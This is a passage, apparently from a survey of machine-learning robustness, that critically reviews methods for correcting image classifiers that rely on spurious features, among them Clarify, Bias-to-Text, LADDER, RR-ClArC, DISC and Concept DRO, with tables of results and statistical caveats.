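CoBalT's gains on more natural photographs are also small. On a nine-class subset of ImageNet, standard training scored 97.9% on the original pictures and 79.2% on versions with random backgrounds. CoBalT scored 97.9% and 80.3%, so most of the drop remained, although part of it may come from the unnatural look of the altered pictures.

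### A test with few exceptions

The Waterbirds validation set contains more than a hundred waterbirds on land, which makes tuning fairly easy. Delzer and Bender studied the harder case where the rare examples are scarce in both the training and validation data. They didn't test JTT, LfF, EIIL or DivDis, but their study shows what happens when group labels are missing or unreliable and there are few rare examples to tune on.

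They used the five tasks on which Bender and colleagues tested counterfactual distillation. The spurious feature is background brightness in *Squares*, the opacity of a watermark in *Smiling*, gender in *Blond*, the colour cast of tissue images from one of two hospitals in *Camelyon17*, and size in *Follicles*.

For each of the first four datasets, they made two versions of 1,000 pictures each, with 800 for training and 200 for validation. In the symmetric version, the spurious feature agrees with the class in 98% of the pictures in each class, so the two rare groups have 8 training and 2 validation pictures each. In the one-sided version, the spurious feature splits one class evenly and is skewed only in the other, which leaves one rare group of the same size. They left the follicle data unchanged, with a weaker correlation.

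Delzer and Bender trained a small network from scratch on each dataset and tried to correct it with five methods. Three of them appeared earlier: DFR, Group DRO and counterfactual distillation. The other two locate the spurious feature as a direction in the network's internal representation. P-ClArC removes that direction, and RR-ClArC penalises the network's sensitivity to it.

Every method except distillation needs group labels. Delzer and Bender ran these methods once with the true labels and once with labels from Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy). SpRAy computes a heat map for each picture that shows how much each part contributed to the model's answer. It then measures how similar two heat maps hᵢ and hⱼ are, for example by

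exp(−‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖² / 2σ²),

where σ sets how close two maps must be to count as similar, and groups the pictures accordingly. Ideally, pictures that the model classified by the watermark end up in one cluster and those it classified by the mouth in another.

The table shows accuracy averaged over the groups, in percent. Where a slash separates two numbers, the first is for true group labels and the second is for SpRAy labels.

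| Dataset | Uncorrected | Distillation | RR-ClArC | P-ClArC | Group DRO | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 | 94.5 | 79.6 / 86.8 | 78.6 / 76.1 | 61.3 / 64.2 | 52.1 / 52.1 |
| Squares, one-sided | 68.1 | 91.5 | 92.4 / 90.4 | 85.2 / 76.2 | 77.1 / 76.8 | 73.9 / 68.8 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 | 79.6 | 68.7 / 57.0 | 65.9 / 64.6 | 56.3 / 59.6 | 57.5 / 54.0 |
| Smiling, one-sided | 59.4 | 86.6 | 80.5 | 65.6 | 64.0 | 58.2 |
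| Blond, symmetric | 72.7 | 79.1 | 74.5 | 74.4 | 73.0 | 73.1 |
| Blond, one-sided | 76.2 | 87.2 | 78.6 | 77.1 | 77.2 | 76.9 |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3 | 78.7 | 81.3 | 72.1 | 72.6 | 63.2 |
| Camelyon17, one-sided | 75.4 | 75.4 | 75.1 / 75.8 | 81.5 / 76.5 | 81.0 / 77.0 | 81.8 / 77.5 |
| Follicles | 72.5 | 83.9 | 79.8 / 68.8 | 76.6 / 78.3 | 79.2 / 73.5 | 82.7 / 76.1 |

Even with true group labels, DFR and Group DRO gained only about 4 and 7 points on average over the nine rows. Eight pictures can't represent a group as varied as blond men. DFR also retrained the last layer on 32 pictures that the network had usually already learned to classify perfectly, so there was almost no error left to learn from. DFR gained 10 points on the follicle data, where it had 93 pictures per group and the network still got some of them wrong. Delzer and Bender acknowledge that separate data for the last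 layer would probably have helped, but they wanted all methods to use the same pictures.

Distillation was best on six of the nine datasets by average group accuracy and on four by worst-group accuracy. It failed on the one-sided tissue images, where its worst-group accuracy dropped from 42.1% to 36.2%, and Delzer and Bender couldn't find out why. Its success elsewhere is weak evidence that supervision is unnecessary, because its teacher model was trained on data without the misleading correlation. This success also doesn't independently confirm the earlier results by Bender and colleagues, because the two papers share authors and their scores for distillation and Group DRO are identical on the symmetric datasets and the follicles. Their scores for DFR differ, by 9.4 points on the follicles.

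### Labels from clustering

SpRAy gave usable group labels for only five of the nine datasets. The labels were nearly perfect on the squares. In the symmetric smiling data, one rare group had 10 pictures, but SpRAy assigned 30 to it, only 6 of them correctly. On the blond data, the clusters often followed background colour instead of gender. On the symmetric tissue images, a black bar across a few pictures from one hospital kept the clustering from separating the images by colour cast.

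The labels also took manual work, because automatic clustering almost never worked. After trying many settings, Delzer and Bender drew the cluster boundaries by hand on a map of the pictures. They knew what they were looking for, and they doubt that someone who didn't would find the same groups.

### Why tuning fails

Better labels would not have solved the problem of choosing settings, because a rare group with two validation pictures can only have a measured accuracy of 0%, 50% or 100%. One picture therefore changes the average accuracy over the four groups by 12.5 points.

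If a rare group has only two test pictures, a model that is right on 30% of that group has a 0.3² = 9% chance of getting both right. If someone tried 50 such models and their results were independent, there would be a 99% chance that at least one looked perfect on the group. A better model, right 80% of the time, would get at least one of the two pictures wrong in 36% of cases. The standard error of an accuracy a measured on n pictures is √(a(1 − a)/n), which for a = 0.8 is 28 points with 2 pictures and 4 points with 100.

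Delzer and Bender found this kind of error repeatedly. On the follicles, the version of P-ClArC with the best validation score reached 76.6% on the test data, while a version that differed in one setting would have reached 81.1%. On the symmetric squares, RR-ClArC did 7 points better with SpRAy labels than with the true ones, although the two sets of labels were almost the same. On the symmetric smiling data with SpRAy labels, the model ranked twelfth in validation would have done about as well on the test as the best model with true labels. The noisy labels therefore still allowed a good correction but made it impossible to recognise. This problem affected DFR and Group DRO less because they have fewer settings to choose.

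### What remains of the objection

The objection does refute the strong claim that a model can't be corrected without labelling its training examples one by one. JTT corrects models on two standard datasets using group labels only for validation, and CoBalT does so without any group labels. The number of annotated examples can therefore be far smaller than the training set, at least when the validation data contain enough examples that break the misleading correlation.

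These methods don't show that class labels are enough, because each also relies on an assumption about the whole dataset, such as "whatever a model learns first is misleading" or "the spurious feature has its own place in the picture". These assumptions need no annotation, but they can't be confirmed from the training data, and a false one can lead to poor results, as EIIL's score of 17.8% shows. Lin and colleagues therefore ask researchers to state such assumptions explicitly.

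Some human judgement also goes into the data before training starts. Lao (2026), in *Position*, argues that unlabelled pictures still carry supervision, because people decide what to photograph, how to frame it and what to include in a dataset. An image search for "cup", for instance, mostly returns cups with the handle on the right. Lao doesn't discuss spurious correlations, but the point applies to CoBalT, which has to use such pictures to learn what counts as a separate object. Its concepts may be less useful for microscope images, which nobody composed around an object.

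A person can check the assumption behind JTT or EIIL by looking at some of the first model's mistakes. Giving these mistakes more weight makes sense if most are waterbirds on land, but not if most are mislabelled or blurred pictures. The person has to judge what the mistakes have in common, but doesn't need a group label for every picture.

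## Correcting a model by describing its error in words

Someone who looks through the waterbirds that a model gets wrong may notice that most of them are in a forest. They can turn that observation into concept-level feedback, which is a single statement that applies to every example in the dataset or in one class. People usually give this feedback after a first round of training, and it usually describes something the model should not rely on.

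Instance-level supervision of N examples is a list of N annotations a₁, …, a_N, such as one group label per picture. Concept-level feedback is one phrase T. A program can act on the phrase only if it has a function s(x, T) whose value, the *concept score*, measures how strongly example x shows the concept. The person supplies only T, so s must come from another source. The human teachers of Bender and colleagues accept or reject one pair of pictures at a time. They need no such function, but each verdict covers only one pair.

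A general warning doesn't count as feedback in this sense. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tests one on models that take both pictures and text. It prompts the model to describe the potentially spurious features in a picture and then answer without using them. The prompt doesn't name a concept, so the model has to find the misleading feature by itself.

### What to ignore and what to use

Lee and colleagues call statements about what a model should not use *negative knowledge*, and they think people are better at giving it than at stating what the model should use. Knowledge of how to recognise things is often tacit, so most people can tell a duck from a crow but would struggle to write down a rule. A model that is mostly right also has only a few consistent faults, while a full list of the features it should use would be long, and the class labels have already supplied much of that information.

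Positive statements help when the model lacks a piece of information. In *Fixing Model Bugs with Natural Language Patches*, Murty, Manning and colleagues (2022) used a small amount of synthetic data to teach language models to follow written corrections, such as "if a review gives 2 stars, the sentiment is negative". One to seven of these corrections then raised accuracy by about 1 to 4 points on different parts of a sentiment dataset. Ordinary fine-tuning needed as many as 100 labelled examples to do equally well.

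Telling a model to ignore a feature excludes only that feature. In the UrbanCars dataset, both the background and a nearby object, such as a fire hydrant, are misleading, so a model told to "ignore the background" can still rely on the object. The instruction "use the shape of the car" would exclude both, if a training procedure could act on it.

### From a phrase to a retrained model

Clarify, the system that Lee and colleagues built, collects negative knowledge about image classifiers and retrains them with it:

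1. The interface shows validation pictures from one class, with those that the model classified correctly on the left and the others on the right.
2. The user compares the two sides and completes the sentence "The AI is often wrong on images that have ___ in it."
3. A text-image model, CLIP, scores every picture against the phrase.
4. The interface splits the pictures at a threshold and shows how well the split separates errors from correct answers. The user can then try another phrase.
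5. A program splits the training pictures of that class in the same way and retrains the classifier's last layer.

CLIP consists of a network for pictures and a network for text, each of which turns its input into a vector, a list of numbers. Its developers trained the two together so that a picture and a text that belong together get vectors pointing in similar directions. If e_I is the vector of picture I and e_T that of phrase T, the concept score is the cosine of the angle between them:

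sim(I, T) = (e_I · e_T) / (‖e_I‖ ‖e_T‖).

For step 4, the program tries every threshold τ. It guesses that the model is wrong on the pictures that score above τ and right on the others. Acc_τ is the accuracy of these guesses, computed separately for the model's errors and its correct answers and then averaged, so that both count equally. The user sees the *error score*,

2 × (max over τ of Acc_τ − 0.5).

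In an invented example, the model misclassifies 40 waterbirds and gets 100 right. The best threshold for "forest" puts 32 of the 40 errors above it, along with 10 of the 100 correct answers. Acc_τ is then (0.80 + 0.90)/2 = 0.85, and the error score is 0.70. A phrase that perfectly separates the errors from the correct answers scores 1.

Retraining divides the training pictures of class c into

D_> = {(xᵢ, yᵢ) : sim(xᵢ, T) > τ} and D_≤ = {(xᵢ, yᵢ) : sim(xᵢ, T) ≤ τ},

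and adjusts the parameters θ of the last layer to minimise the larger of the two average losses:

max( L(f_θ, D_>), L(f_θ, D_≤) ).

This is the Group DRO objective, applied to two groups found by a program. If CLIP recognised forests perfectly, D_> would contain the 56 waterbirds on land and D_≤ the 1,057 on water. Training would then concentrate on the 56 while their average loss was higher. Lee and colleagues also tried weighting the two subsets equally, but their results tables don't show which version produced which number.

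The formula treats the two subsets alike, so a phrase can describe either one. "Water" and "forest" divide the waterbirds in roughly the same way, with the subsets swapped. This is probably why "forest", "water" and "no water" are all among the participants' most successful phrases, although participants were asked only what the errors contain.

As written, the formula includes only pictures from class c, so a model could minimise it by answering c every time. Training must therefore also include the other classes, but Lee and colleagues don't state how much weight they get. Too little weight on landbirds would make the model call more of them waterbirds.

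The formula trains the model to do well on both subsets but doesn't explicitly make it ignore anything. This has the intended effect if the phrase names a spurious feature. But one participant typed "motion blur or can't make out a real bird". With that phrase, training puts more weight on pictures that are just hard to classify, and there may be no misleading cue to remove.

### A label on every picture

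The user writes one phrase, but after step 5 every training picture in the class is labelled "matches" or "doesn't match". Clarify therefore replaces the annotator of individual pictures with a model that already recognises the concept. CLIP can do this because it learned from 400 million pictures with accompanying text, most of which somebody had to write. This saves labelling work for a developer who can download CLIP, but it depends on that earlier supervision. *Debiased Prompt Tuning in Vision-Language Model without Annotations* (2025) obtains labels from text descriptions in a similar way and calls them pseudo-group annotations.

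When the group that matters is small, even a good concept score produces a mixed subset. Suppose CLIP correctly matches 90% of the waterbirds on land to "forest" and wrongly matches 5% of those on water. D_> then contains about 50 waterbirds on land and 53 on water, so more than half of its pictures are from the wrong group. Its average loss still rises and falls with the loss on the rare group, but by less than it would if true group labels were used to choose the subset.

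CLIP's mistakes also follow patterns. *From What to How* (2025) describes more than 220 cases in which parts of CLIP respond to the wrong thing. Some involve words with two meanings, such as "crane", or compound names, such as "Egyptian cat". In others, CLIP reacts to writing in the picture or relies on spurious visual correlations of its own. Scoring pictures by text was more robust to spurious correlations than a linear classifier trained on CLIP's picture vectors, but much worse with ambiguous words and with writing. Larger versions of CLIP did better. Clarify's interface shows which pictures match the user's phrase, so the user can catch some of these errors and reword the phrase, for example by replacing "red" with "red square" or "crimson".

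Rewording doesn't help if CLIP's training data included little about the subject. Lee and colleagues say its coverage of medical and scientific images is limited, and they restrict their claims to faults that a user can describe briefly.

### The study with 26 participants

Lee and colleagues recruited 26 people through Prolific, a website for paid studies. According to the project's code repository, the participants lived in the United States, spoke English as their first language and had some programming experience. They didn't need to know about machine learning. After a short tutorial, each participant described the errors of one model on Waterbirds and one on CelebA, for the class with the highest error rate. This took an average of 2.7 minutes per dataset. The researchers then retrained a model with each description.

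The table compares the results with those of other methods. All of them start from the same frozen CLIP network, which may be why DFR and Group DRO do worse here than in the experiments of Kirichenko and colleagues.

| Method | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, average | CelebA, worst group | CelebA, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 63.4% | 96.0% | 31.1% | 95.4% |
| Standard training, classes balanced | 48.6% | 95.2% | 65.8% | 93.4% |
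| Clarify, average participant | 69.8% | 84.1% | 83.7% | 93.2% |
| Clarify, best participant | 82.5% | 90.7% | 88.8% | 92.9% |
| Clarify, one of its developers | 75.7% | 83.8% | 89.1% | 92.1% |
| DFR | 78.7% | 90.8% | 90.6% | 91.9% |
| Group DRO | 81.3% | 88.1% | 89.2% | 91.8% |
| Contrastive adapter | 83.7% | 89.4% | 90.0% | 90.7% |

On CelebA, a few minutes of work by an untrained person achieved most of the improvement that group labels give. On Waterbirds, the average participant raised worst-group accuracy by 6.4 points but lowered average accuracy by 11.9. This is a worse trade-off than Group DRO's, which raised worst-group accuracy by 17.9 points and lowered average accuracy by 7.9. The best participant did about as well as Group DRO, so part of the shortfall comes from the participants' phrases rather than the method.

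Most participants found the fault in the Waterbirds model. Of the 25 listed phrases with a participant's highest error score, 18 name something in the background, such as "trees" or "sandy beaches". The others include "ducks", "wings" and "birds". Lee and colleagues report that some people described the class itself or noticed only large, obvious objects. One participant wrote that "finding that weakness was hard".

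The last row of the table, the contrastive adapter, comes from an appendix. The adapter is a small network that a developer trains on top of CLIP. Lee and colleagues list it as using class labels and additional parameters, but no text feedback or group labels. On both datasets, it did better in the worst group than the best participant did. Lee and colleagues' claim that Clarify consistently outperforms methods that use only class labels therefore holds for the methods in the main comparison, but not for the adapter.

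The gain on Waterbirds also shrinks with a better network. With a larger version of CLIP, standard training already reached 79.5% accuracy in the worst group, and a developer's phrases raised this to 81.8%, compared with 88.5% for Group DRO. Lee and colleagues compare the 81.8% with the 45.2% of RoboShot, which uses a language model to improve CLIP's text prompts. But RoboShot doesn't train on labelled bird pictures, and standard training alone accounts for 34.3 of the 36.6 points between the two methods.

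### Choosing the phrase and the baseline

Participants tried about three or four phrases each on Waterbirds. Lee and colleagues retrained a model with every phrase and, for each participant, kept the one with the highest worst-group accuracy. A user of the method would not have the group labels needed to compute this accuracy, and would instead choose by the error score, which needs only class labels. The averages of 69.8% and 83.7% already take each participant's best phrase, so choosing by error score can't improve on them and may give worse ones.

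On CelebA, the phrase with the highest error score often differed from the phrase with the best worst-group accuracy. "Men" or "males" had the highest error score for at least nine participants, which fits the known problem with blond men. Only four of the 26 phrases with the best worst-group accuracy mention men. The others include "smiles", "glasses", "buns", "pink" and "white backgrounds".

These phrases have no obvious connection with blond men, yet worst-group accuracy varied little between participants (the standard deviation was 3.1 points, compared with 9.0 on Waterbirds), so the content of the phrase seems to have mattered less than one would expect. One explanation is that any split of the blond class gives blond people more weight in training. Balancing the classes, without any feedback, raised worst-group accuracy from 31.1% to 65.8%. Another explanation is that CLIP's scores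 for "glasses" or "buns" differ between men and women. Retraining with a random split of the class would help distinguish these explanations, but Lee and colleagues don't report such a test.

The introduction to *Clarify* gives an average gain of 17.1% in worst-group accuracy over the two datasets, as did Lee and colleagues in the abstract of their first version. An abstract of the same project under another title, *Interactive Model Correction with Natural Language*, gives 7.3%. The gain depends heavily on the baseline, as a calculation from the published accuracies shows:

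| Baseline | Gain on Waterbirds | Gain on CelebA | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 6.4 | 52.6 | 29.5 |
| Standard training, classes balanced | 21.2 | 17.9 | 19.6 |
| CLIP with a prompt for each class, no training | 33.2 | 9.7 | 21.5 |
| CLIP with a prompt for each group, no training | 13.9 | 12.9 | 13.4 |
| Best of these four on each dataset | 6.4 | 9.7 | 8.1 |

No method in the main comparison gives 17.1 when used as the baseline for both datasets. The last row is the fairest comparison for someone who has no group labels and would otherwise use the best simple method, although picking that method would require some group labels. Lee and colleagues report that the gains are statistically significant. Their test accounts for differences between participants, but not for the selection of each participant's best phrase.

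### Thirty-one weaknesses in ImageNet

Researchers already knew about the faults in Waterbirds and CelebA. ImageNet is a more realistic test because the user has to find faults that nobody planted. It has 1,000 classes, so Lee and colleagues used software to narrow the search. They kept classes on which the model was right between 20% and 80% of the time, used another program to caption the pictures, and extracted up to 50 keywords per class. They then went through the 100 classes whose keywords had the highest error scores, with the ten best keywords shown on screen as suggestions.

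They annotated the classes themselves, recording 31 phrases, each for a different class, such as "tall grass" for "partridge", "pond" for "terrapin" and "museum display" for "breastplate". The standard model averaged 21.1% accuracy on the pictures in the harder part of each class. Retraining on the same ImageNet pictures with new weights raised this to 28.7%, and overall accuracy fell by 0.2 points.

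Lee and colleagues used validation pictures both to choose the phrases and thresholds and to measure the improvement. They describe no separate set for the final measurement. ImageNet has only 50 validation pictures per class, though the retraining didn't use them.

With so few pictures, even a meaningless phrase can seem to describe the errors. Suppose a model is right on 25 of the 50 pictures, and CLIP's scores for some keyword are unrelated to which ones. The program picks the best threshold for each keyword, so this one has a 1.8% chance of an error score of 0.4 or more. At least one of 50 independent keywords like this would reach 0.4 in 59% of classes. A keyword with that score might match 18 of the 25 errors and 8 of the 25 correct answers. The model's accuracy would then be 31% on the matching pictures and 71% on the rest, entirely by chance. Real keywords overlap in meaning, which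 makes the effect smaller, and a person would reject the silliest ones.

Chance can also inflate the improvement. A subgroup found in this way contains pictures that the old model happened to get wrong. A new model that makes somewhat different mistakes will tend to do better on them, whether or not the phrase described a real weakness.

There is good evidence, though, that most of the weaknesses are real. Lee and colleagues applied the phrases to ImageNet-V2, a separate test set, and the standard model did worse on the part predicted to be harder in 25 of the 31 classes. With meaningless phrases, this would have happened in about half. They report this check only for the standard model, so it doesn't show whether retraining repaired the weaknesses.

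The repair was modest, since the retrained model still misclassified more than 70% of the pictures in the hard subgroups. A 0.2-point drop in accuracy over 50,000 validation pictures means about 100 more errors. The 31 classes have 1,550 validation pictures in total, and if half of these belong to the hard subgroups, a 7.6-point improvement in accuracy there corrects only about 60 errors. Retraining may still be worthwhile if errors concentrated in one kind of picture do more harm than scattered ones.

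### What the phrases describe

A description that fits a model's errors may not identify their cause. Researchers who had earlier tested CLIP on animal photographs attributed its errors mainly to the background. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) measured which parts of each picture affected CLIP's answer, and attributed the errors to unusual viewpoints, differences in scale and confusion between similar classes.

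The same may be true of some of the 31 phrases. The model tends to fail on bighorn sheep on a "rocky hillside", which is where bighorn sheep live. ImageNet also has classes for rams and ibexes, so the model may be confusing similar animals in similar places. In that case the hillside would be a sign of the difficulty rather than something the model wrongly relies on. "Black minivan" looks like a subtype of the class "minivan", as "tea cup" does for "cup". "Desk and laptop" for the class "mouse" may reflect a problem with the labels: a photograph of a desk can show both a mouse and a computer, ImageNet has a class for each, and the annotators had to pick one.

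In *Discovering and Mitigating Visual Biases through Keyword Explanation*, Kim, Mo and colleagues (2023) found this ambiguity in ImageNet when the keyword "desk" came up for misclassified pictures of computer mice. They also found pictures of bees that were labelled "fly" but that the model had correctly classified as bees. If a Clarify user described the error in the class "fly" as "bee", retraining would push the model to classify bees as flies.

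A more direct test is to add the concept to a picture and see whether the model's answer changes. *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings* (2024) uses an image generator to run this test on a version of CLIP fine-tuned on ImageNet. In the three cases it tabulates, adding the suspected concept made the model much less likely to recognise the object shown and much more likely to name a class that wasn't in the picture. Generated pictures may differ from photographs in other ways, but a test like this could establish which of the 31 phrases name features the model relies on.

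### Leaving out the user

Bias-to-Text, the method of Kim and colleagues, finds the phrase without a user. A program writes captions for the misclassified pictures of a class and extracts common keywords. It then ranks each keyword a by

sim(a, D_wrong) − sim(a, D_correct),

where each term is CLIP's average similarity between the keyword and the misclassified or correctly classified pictures. For the waterbirds, "bamboo forest" scored 3.61 and "forest" 2.27, while "bird" scored −0.09. (The published scores appear to be the difference multiplied by 100.) Most participants in the Clarify study arrived at much the same words.

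Kim and colleagues then had CLIP assign every picture to a group by comparing it with prompts such as "a photo of a bird in the forest", and trained a model on these groups with Group DRO. Worst-group accuracy was 90.7% on Waterbirds and 90.4% on CelebA, compared with 89.9% and 90.0% when training with the true group labels. These figures aren't comparable with those for Clarify, which retrained only the last layer of a different network. But they show that a program can find words that describe a well-known fault, and that CLIP can use those words to produce group labels good enough for training.

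On ImageNet, Lee and colleagues found Bias-to-Text less reliable. They retrained with their own procedure, using its highest-ranked keyword for each class. The subgroups were easier to begin with, at 45.2% accuracy, and retraining lowered this slightly to 44.3%. Some keywords applied to very few pictures. The one for "spotlight" was "street lamp", which applied to a single picture. The drop in accuracy is also evidence against the idea that any reweighting would have produced Clarify's gain, although these subgroups were less extreme, so their accuracy had less room to rise by chance.

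The comparison is somewhat unfair to Bias-to-Text. Kim and colleagues use only keywords that score above 1.0 when they infer group labels, and the best keywords for "academic gown" and "loupe" scored 0.51 and 0.01. They also write that the method should assist people, not fully replace them. Clarify's annotators had help from a program on ImageNet too, where captions and keywords determined which classes they saw. Lee and colleagues dismiss the keyword "goat" for bighorn sheep as too close to the class name. But the model recognised only 1 of the 17 pictures with "goat" in their captions, and the word may be closer to the cause of the error than "rocky hillside".

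A language model can also propose the phrase. Ghosh, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *LADDER*, developed the closest later relative of Clarify:

1. For each class, average the classifier's internal vectors over the pictures it gets right and over those it gets wrong, after translating them into the vector space of a text-image model. Subtract the second average from the first.
2. From a collection of captions or medical reports, retrieve the 100 or 200 sentences most similar to this difference. They describe what the correctly classified pictures have and the others lack.
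3. Give the sentences to GPT-4o, which proposes attributes that the classifier may rely on and writes test sentences for each.
4. Score every picture by its similarity to the average of the test sentences. Low-scoring pictures are a suspected weakness if their error rate exceeds that of the class by at least 10%.
5. For each attribute, use the scores as group labels, build a balanced set from held-out pictures and retrain the last layer, as in DFR.

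This produces a separate last layer for each attribute. For a new picture, the program uses the layer whose attribute has the highest score. The method can therefore handle several spurious features, whereas Clarify keeps one phrase per class. For waterbirds, the retrieved sentences mention the ocean and boats. For collapsed lungs on chest X-rays, they mention chest tubes. Doctors insert these tubes to treat the condition, so a classifier can use them as a shortcut.

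Ghosh and colleagues tested the method on three natural and three medical datasets and report that it outperformed earlier methods. For the medical data, they used text-image models trained on X-rays and mammograms, which addresses the limited coverage that Lee and colleagues found in CLIP. The language model cost about $28 in total. They describe the method as annotation-free, but the chest X-ray version takes its sentences from radiology reports, so it still relies on expert descriptions, although radiologists didn't write them specifically for the correction.

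A language model can even suggest possible biases without seeing any errors. *PRISM* (2025) gives it the names of the classes and asks for attributes that might bias a classifier. Its suggestions are plausible for those classes, but may not match what a particular model gets wrong. They are most useful for faults that don't show up in the validation data. Clarify's participants could spot the problem with forest backgrounds because half of the waterbirds in the validation set are on land. If that set were as skewed as the training data, only about one in twenty would be. *HiBug2* (2025) therefore has a language model predict further weaknesses, and varies the descriptions of known ones by swapping in related words. *GH-ESD* (2025) warns that automatic hypotheses may still be incomplete, and calls for combining them with human reasoning.

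People are also needed to decide which errors to correct. In *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* (2024), a program groups pictures by activity inside the network, and a person inspects the groups on which the model does badly. Poor accuracy on blond men is judged unacceptable and leads to retraining, but the person leaves alone the group whose hair is between blond and brown, because errors there are reasonable. Clarify has no such step and uses "darker blonde" in retraining just as it uses "men".

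## Correcting a model through its internal concepts

A Clarify user types a phrase describing pictures, and a separate model, CLIP, matches it to the pictures it fits. Feedback can also act on the classifier's *activations*, the list of numbers that each layer produces from a picture. If the classifier relies on the background, its activations must contain information about the background. A developer who finds where that information is can delete it or train the model not to respond to it.

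### Finding the direction of a concept

A network can be split at one layer into two parts. The first turns a picture x into activations a(x), and the second, the head f̃, turns the activations into an answer. To find the concept "water", a developer collects pictures with and without water, computes their activations and fits a linear classifier that separates the two sets. The classifier's weights form a *concept activation vector* (CAV), which points from the pictures without water towards those with it. A new picture's concept score is how far its activations lie along this vector. The pictures used to fit the classifier don't have to come from the training data or show any birds.

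The vector that best separates the two sets can differ from the direction in which the concept moves the activations. Suppose a layer has two activations, a₁ = t + n and a₂ = n, where t is 1 for pictures with water and 0 for the rest, and n is shared noise. The difference a₁ − a₂ equals t, so the classifier learns the vector (1, −1). But adding water to a picture changes only a₁, so the concept's direction is (1, 0).

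Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues (2024), in *From Hope to Safety*, therefore recommend a vector based on correlation:

h = Σ (a(x) − ā)(t − t̄),

where ā and t̄ are the averages of a(x) and t over the example pictures. In the two-number example, the noise averages out because it is unrelated to t, and h is a multiple of (1, 0). To test this on real networks, they added known artefacts to pictures and measured how the activations moved. In one network, the cosine similarity between h and the average movement was above 0.9, compared with less than 0.6 for vectors from ordinary linear classifiers.

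### Penalising or deleting the direction

RR-ClArC, the method of Dreyer and colleagues, adds a penalty to the ordinary training loss:

L_RR(x) = (∇ₐ f̃(a(x)) · h)².

The gradient ∇ₐ f̃ measures how much the output changes when each activation changes slightly. Its product with h measures how much the output changes when the activations move slightly in the direction of the concept. Training keeps the layers before the split fixed because the network could otherwise learn to represent the concept along another direction, which the penalty would not cover.

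The two-number example shows why the choice of the vector h matters. If the head computes a₁ + a₂, its gradient is (1, 1). With h = (1, −1), the penalty is (1 − 1)² = 0, although adding water still raises the output by 1. With h = (1, 0), the penalty is 1, so training will reduce the head's reliance on a₁.

This is the same idea as Ross and colleagues' penalty on marked pixels, but it also works for spurious features that have no specific location, such as a colour cast, which can be a single direction in the activations. The penalty can also apply to only one class, so that a network stops using a timestamp to recognise one kind of fish but still uses similar digits to recognise digital clocks.

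Two older methods use the same vector differently. P-ClArC removes the concept when the model is in use by setting every picture's activation along h to the average for pictures without the artefact. A-ClArC adds the concept during training by giving every picture the artefact's usual activation, so the artefact no longer distinguishes the classes.

Dreyer and colleagues compared the methods on four datasets. In three of them, they added an artefact to one class: extra brightness in X-rays of hands, an almost invisible pattern in pictures of skin lesions, and a timestamp in ImageNet photographs. In the fourth, CelebA, they used an existing correlation between visible collars and non-blond hair. Each pair of percentages gives accuracy on clean test pictures, then on pictures with the artefact.

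| Method | Brightness | Hidden pattern | Timestamp | Collar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 78.8 / 49.8 | 76.2 / 34.9 | 68.7 / 43.5 | 93.7 / 82.8 |
| Penalty on marked pixels | 78.8 / 49.8 | 76.7 / 42.8 | 68.6 / 49.6 | 93.7 / 91.2 |
| P-ClArC | 78.9 / 77.4 | 75.1 / 49.0 | 68.3 / 62.6 | 56.6 / 60.8 |
| A-ClArC | 77.8 / 69.0 | 75.2 / 49.5 | 67.7 / 60.9 | 93.0 / 90.4 |
| RR-ClArC | 78.8 / 77.7 | 74.3 / 57.0 | 68.5 / 62.6 | 93.6 / 92.6 |

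As expected, the pixel penalty did not help with brightness, because the marked region had to cover the whole picture. Deleting the direction with P-ClArC worked almost as well as RR-ClArC on brightness and equally well on the timestamp, but it ruined the hair classifier even on clean pictures. With another network, it reduced clean accuracy on the skin lesions from 84.2% to 19.7%. The direction probably overlapped with information that the model needed, and the head was not retrained to work without it.

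These conditions favour RR-ClArC, because the researchers knew exactly which pictures contained the artefact in three of the datasets. The method was less consistent when Delzer and Bender tested it with few counterexamples.

### Concept banks and example sets

A developer who doesn't know which concept is misleading can test many. DISC, from Wu, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023), in *Discover and Cure*, uses a *concept bank* of 224 concepts with 200 generated pictures for each. It computes a CAV vᵢ for every concept and divides the training pictures into clusters. For each cluster j, it then calculates M_j, the gradient of the loss with respect to the last layer's weights. The product vᵢ · M_j indicates how training on that cluster alone would change the model's use of concept i. DISC treats the concept as spurious to the extent that this product varies between clusters:

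Sᵢ = Var over j of (vᵢ · M_j), taken for the class most strongly tied to the concept.

If "bed" is a suspect concept for cats, DISC blends pictures of beds into pictures of dogs and leaves the label "dog" unchanged. It repeats both steps throughout training.

DISC relies on spurious concepts being less evenly spread across the clusters than core ones, so it can't work if every cat in the data is on a bed, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge. On cat and dog photographs from MetaShift, a collection sorted by surroundings, DISC raised worst-group accuracy from 62.1% to 73.5%, while Group DRO reached 66.0%. Its 88.7% on Waterbirds is weaker evidence, because the researchers also gave the rare groups more weight, which requires group labels. That weighting alone gave 76.2%.

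If the concept is already known, example pictures can replace a phrase. In *Label-Efficient Group Robustness via Out-of-Distribution Concept Curation*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024) used an image generator to make 50 pictures of land and 50 of water. From these they computed a CAV in a network already trained in the standard way on Waterbirds, and scored every training and validation picture along that CAV. The scores formed two overlapping clusters, which served as background labels. They then ran Group DRO with these labels, and so called the method Concept DRO.

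Its worst-group accuracy was 88.8% on Waterbirds and 88.0% on CelebA, about one point below Group DRO with true labels, even though many of the inferred labels were wrong (their average precision on Waterbirds was 76.3%). The biased network's reliance on the background helps because it makes land and water easy to separate in the activations.

Yang and colleagues describe Concept DRO as robust to the quality of the example pictures, but it can fail to correct a model when the prompts for those pictures describe the right concept too vaguely. Their main prompts named bamboo, broadleaf trees, ocean and lake, which are exactly the backgrounds in Waterbirds. When they asked instead for "a photo of a land background" and its water equivalent, worst-group accuracy was 53.1%, below the 62.6% of standard training. Prompts about the habitats of landbirds and waterbirds gave 80.1%.

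### Models that predict concepts first

In an ordinary network, somebody has to search for the concepts. A *concept bottleneck model* computes them openly. Its first part, g, turns a picture into m concept scores, such as "hooked beak" or "yellow belly", and its second part, often a simple linear classifier, predicts the label from these scores alone:

ŷ = f(g(x)), with g(x) = (c₁, …, c_m).

A user can correct a wrong concept score for one picture and see whether the model's answer changes. But the correction applies only to that picture, so a model that relies on "beach" will make the same mistake on the next one.

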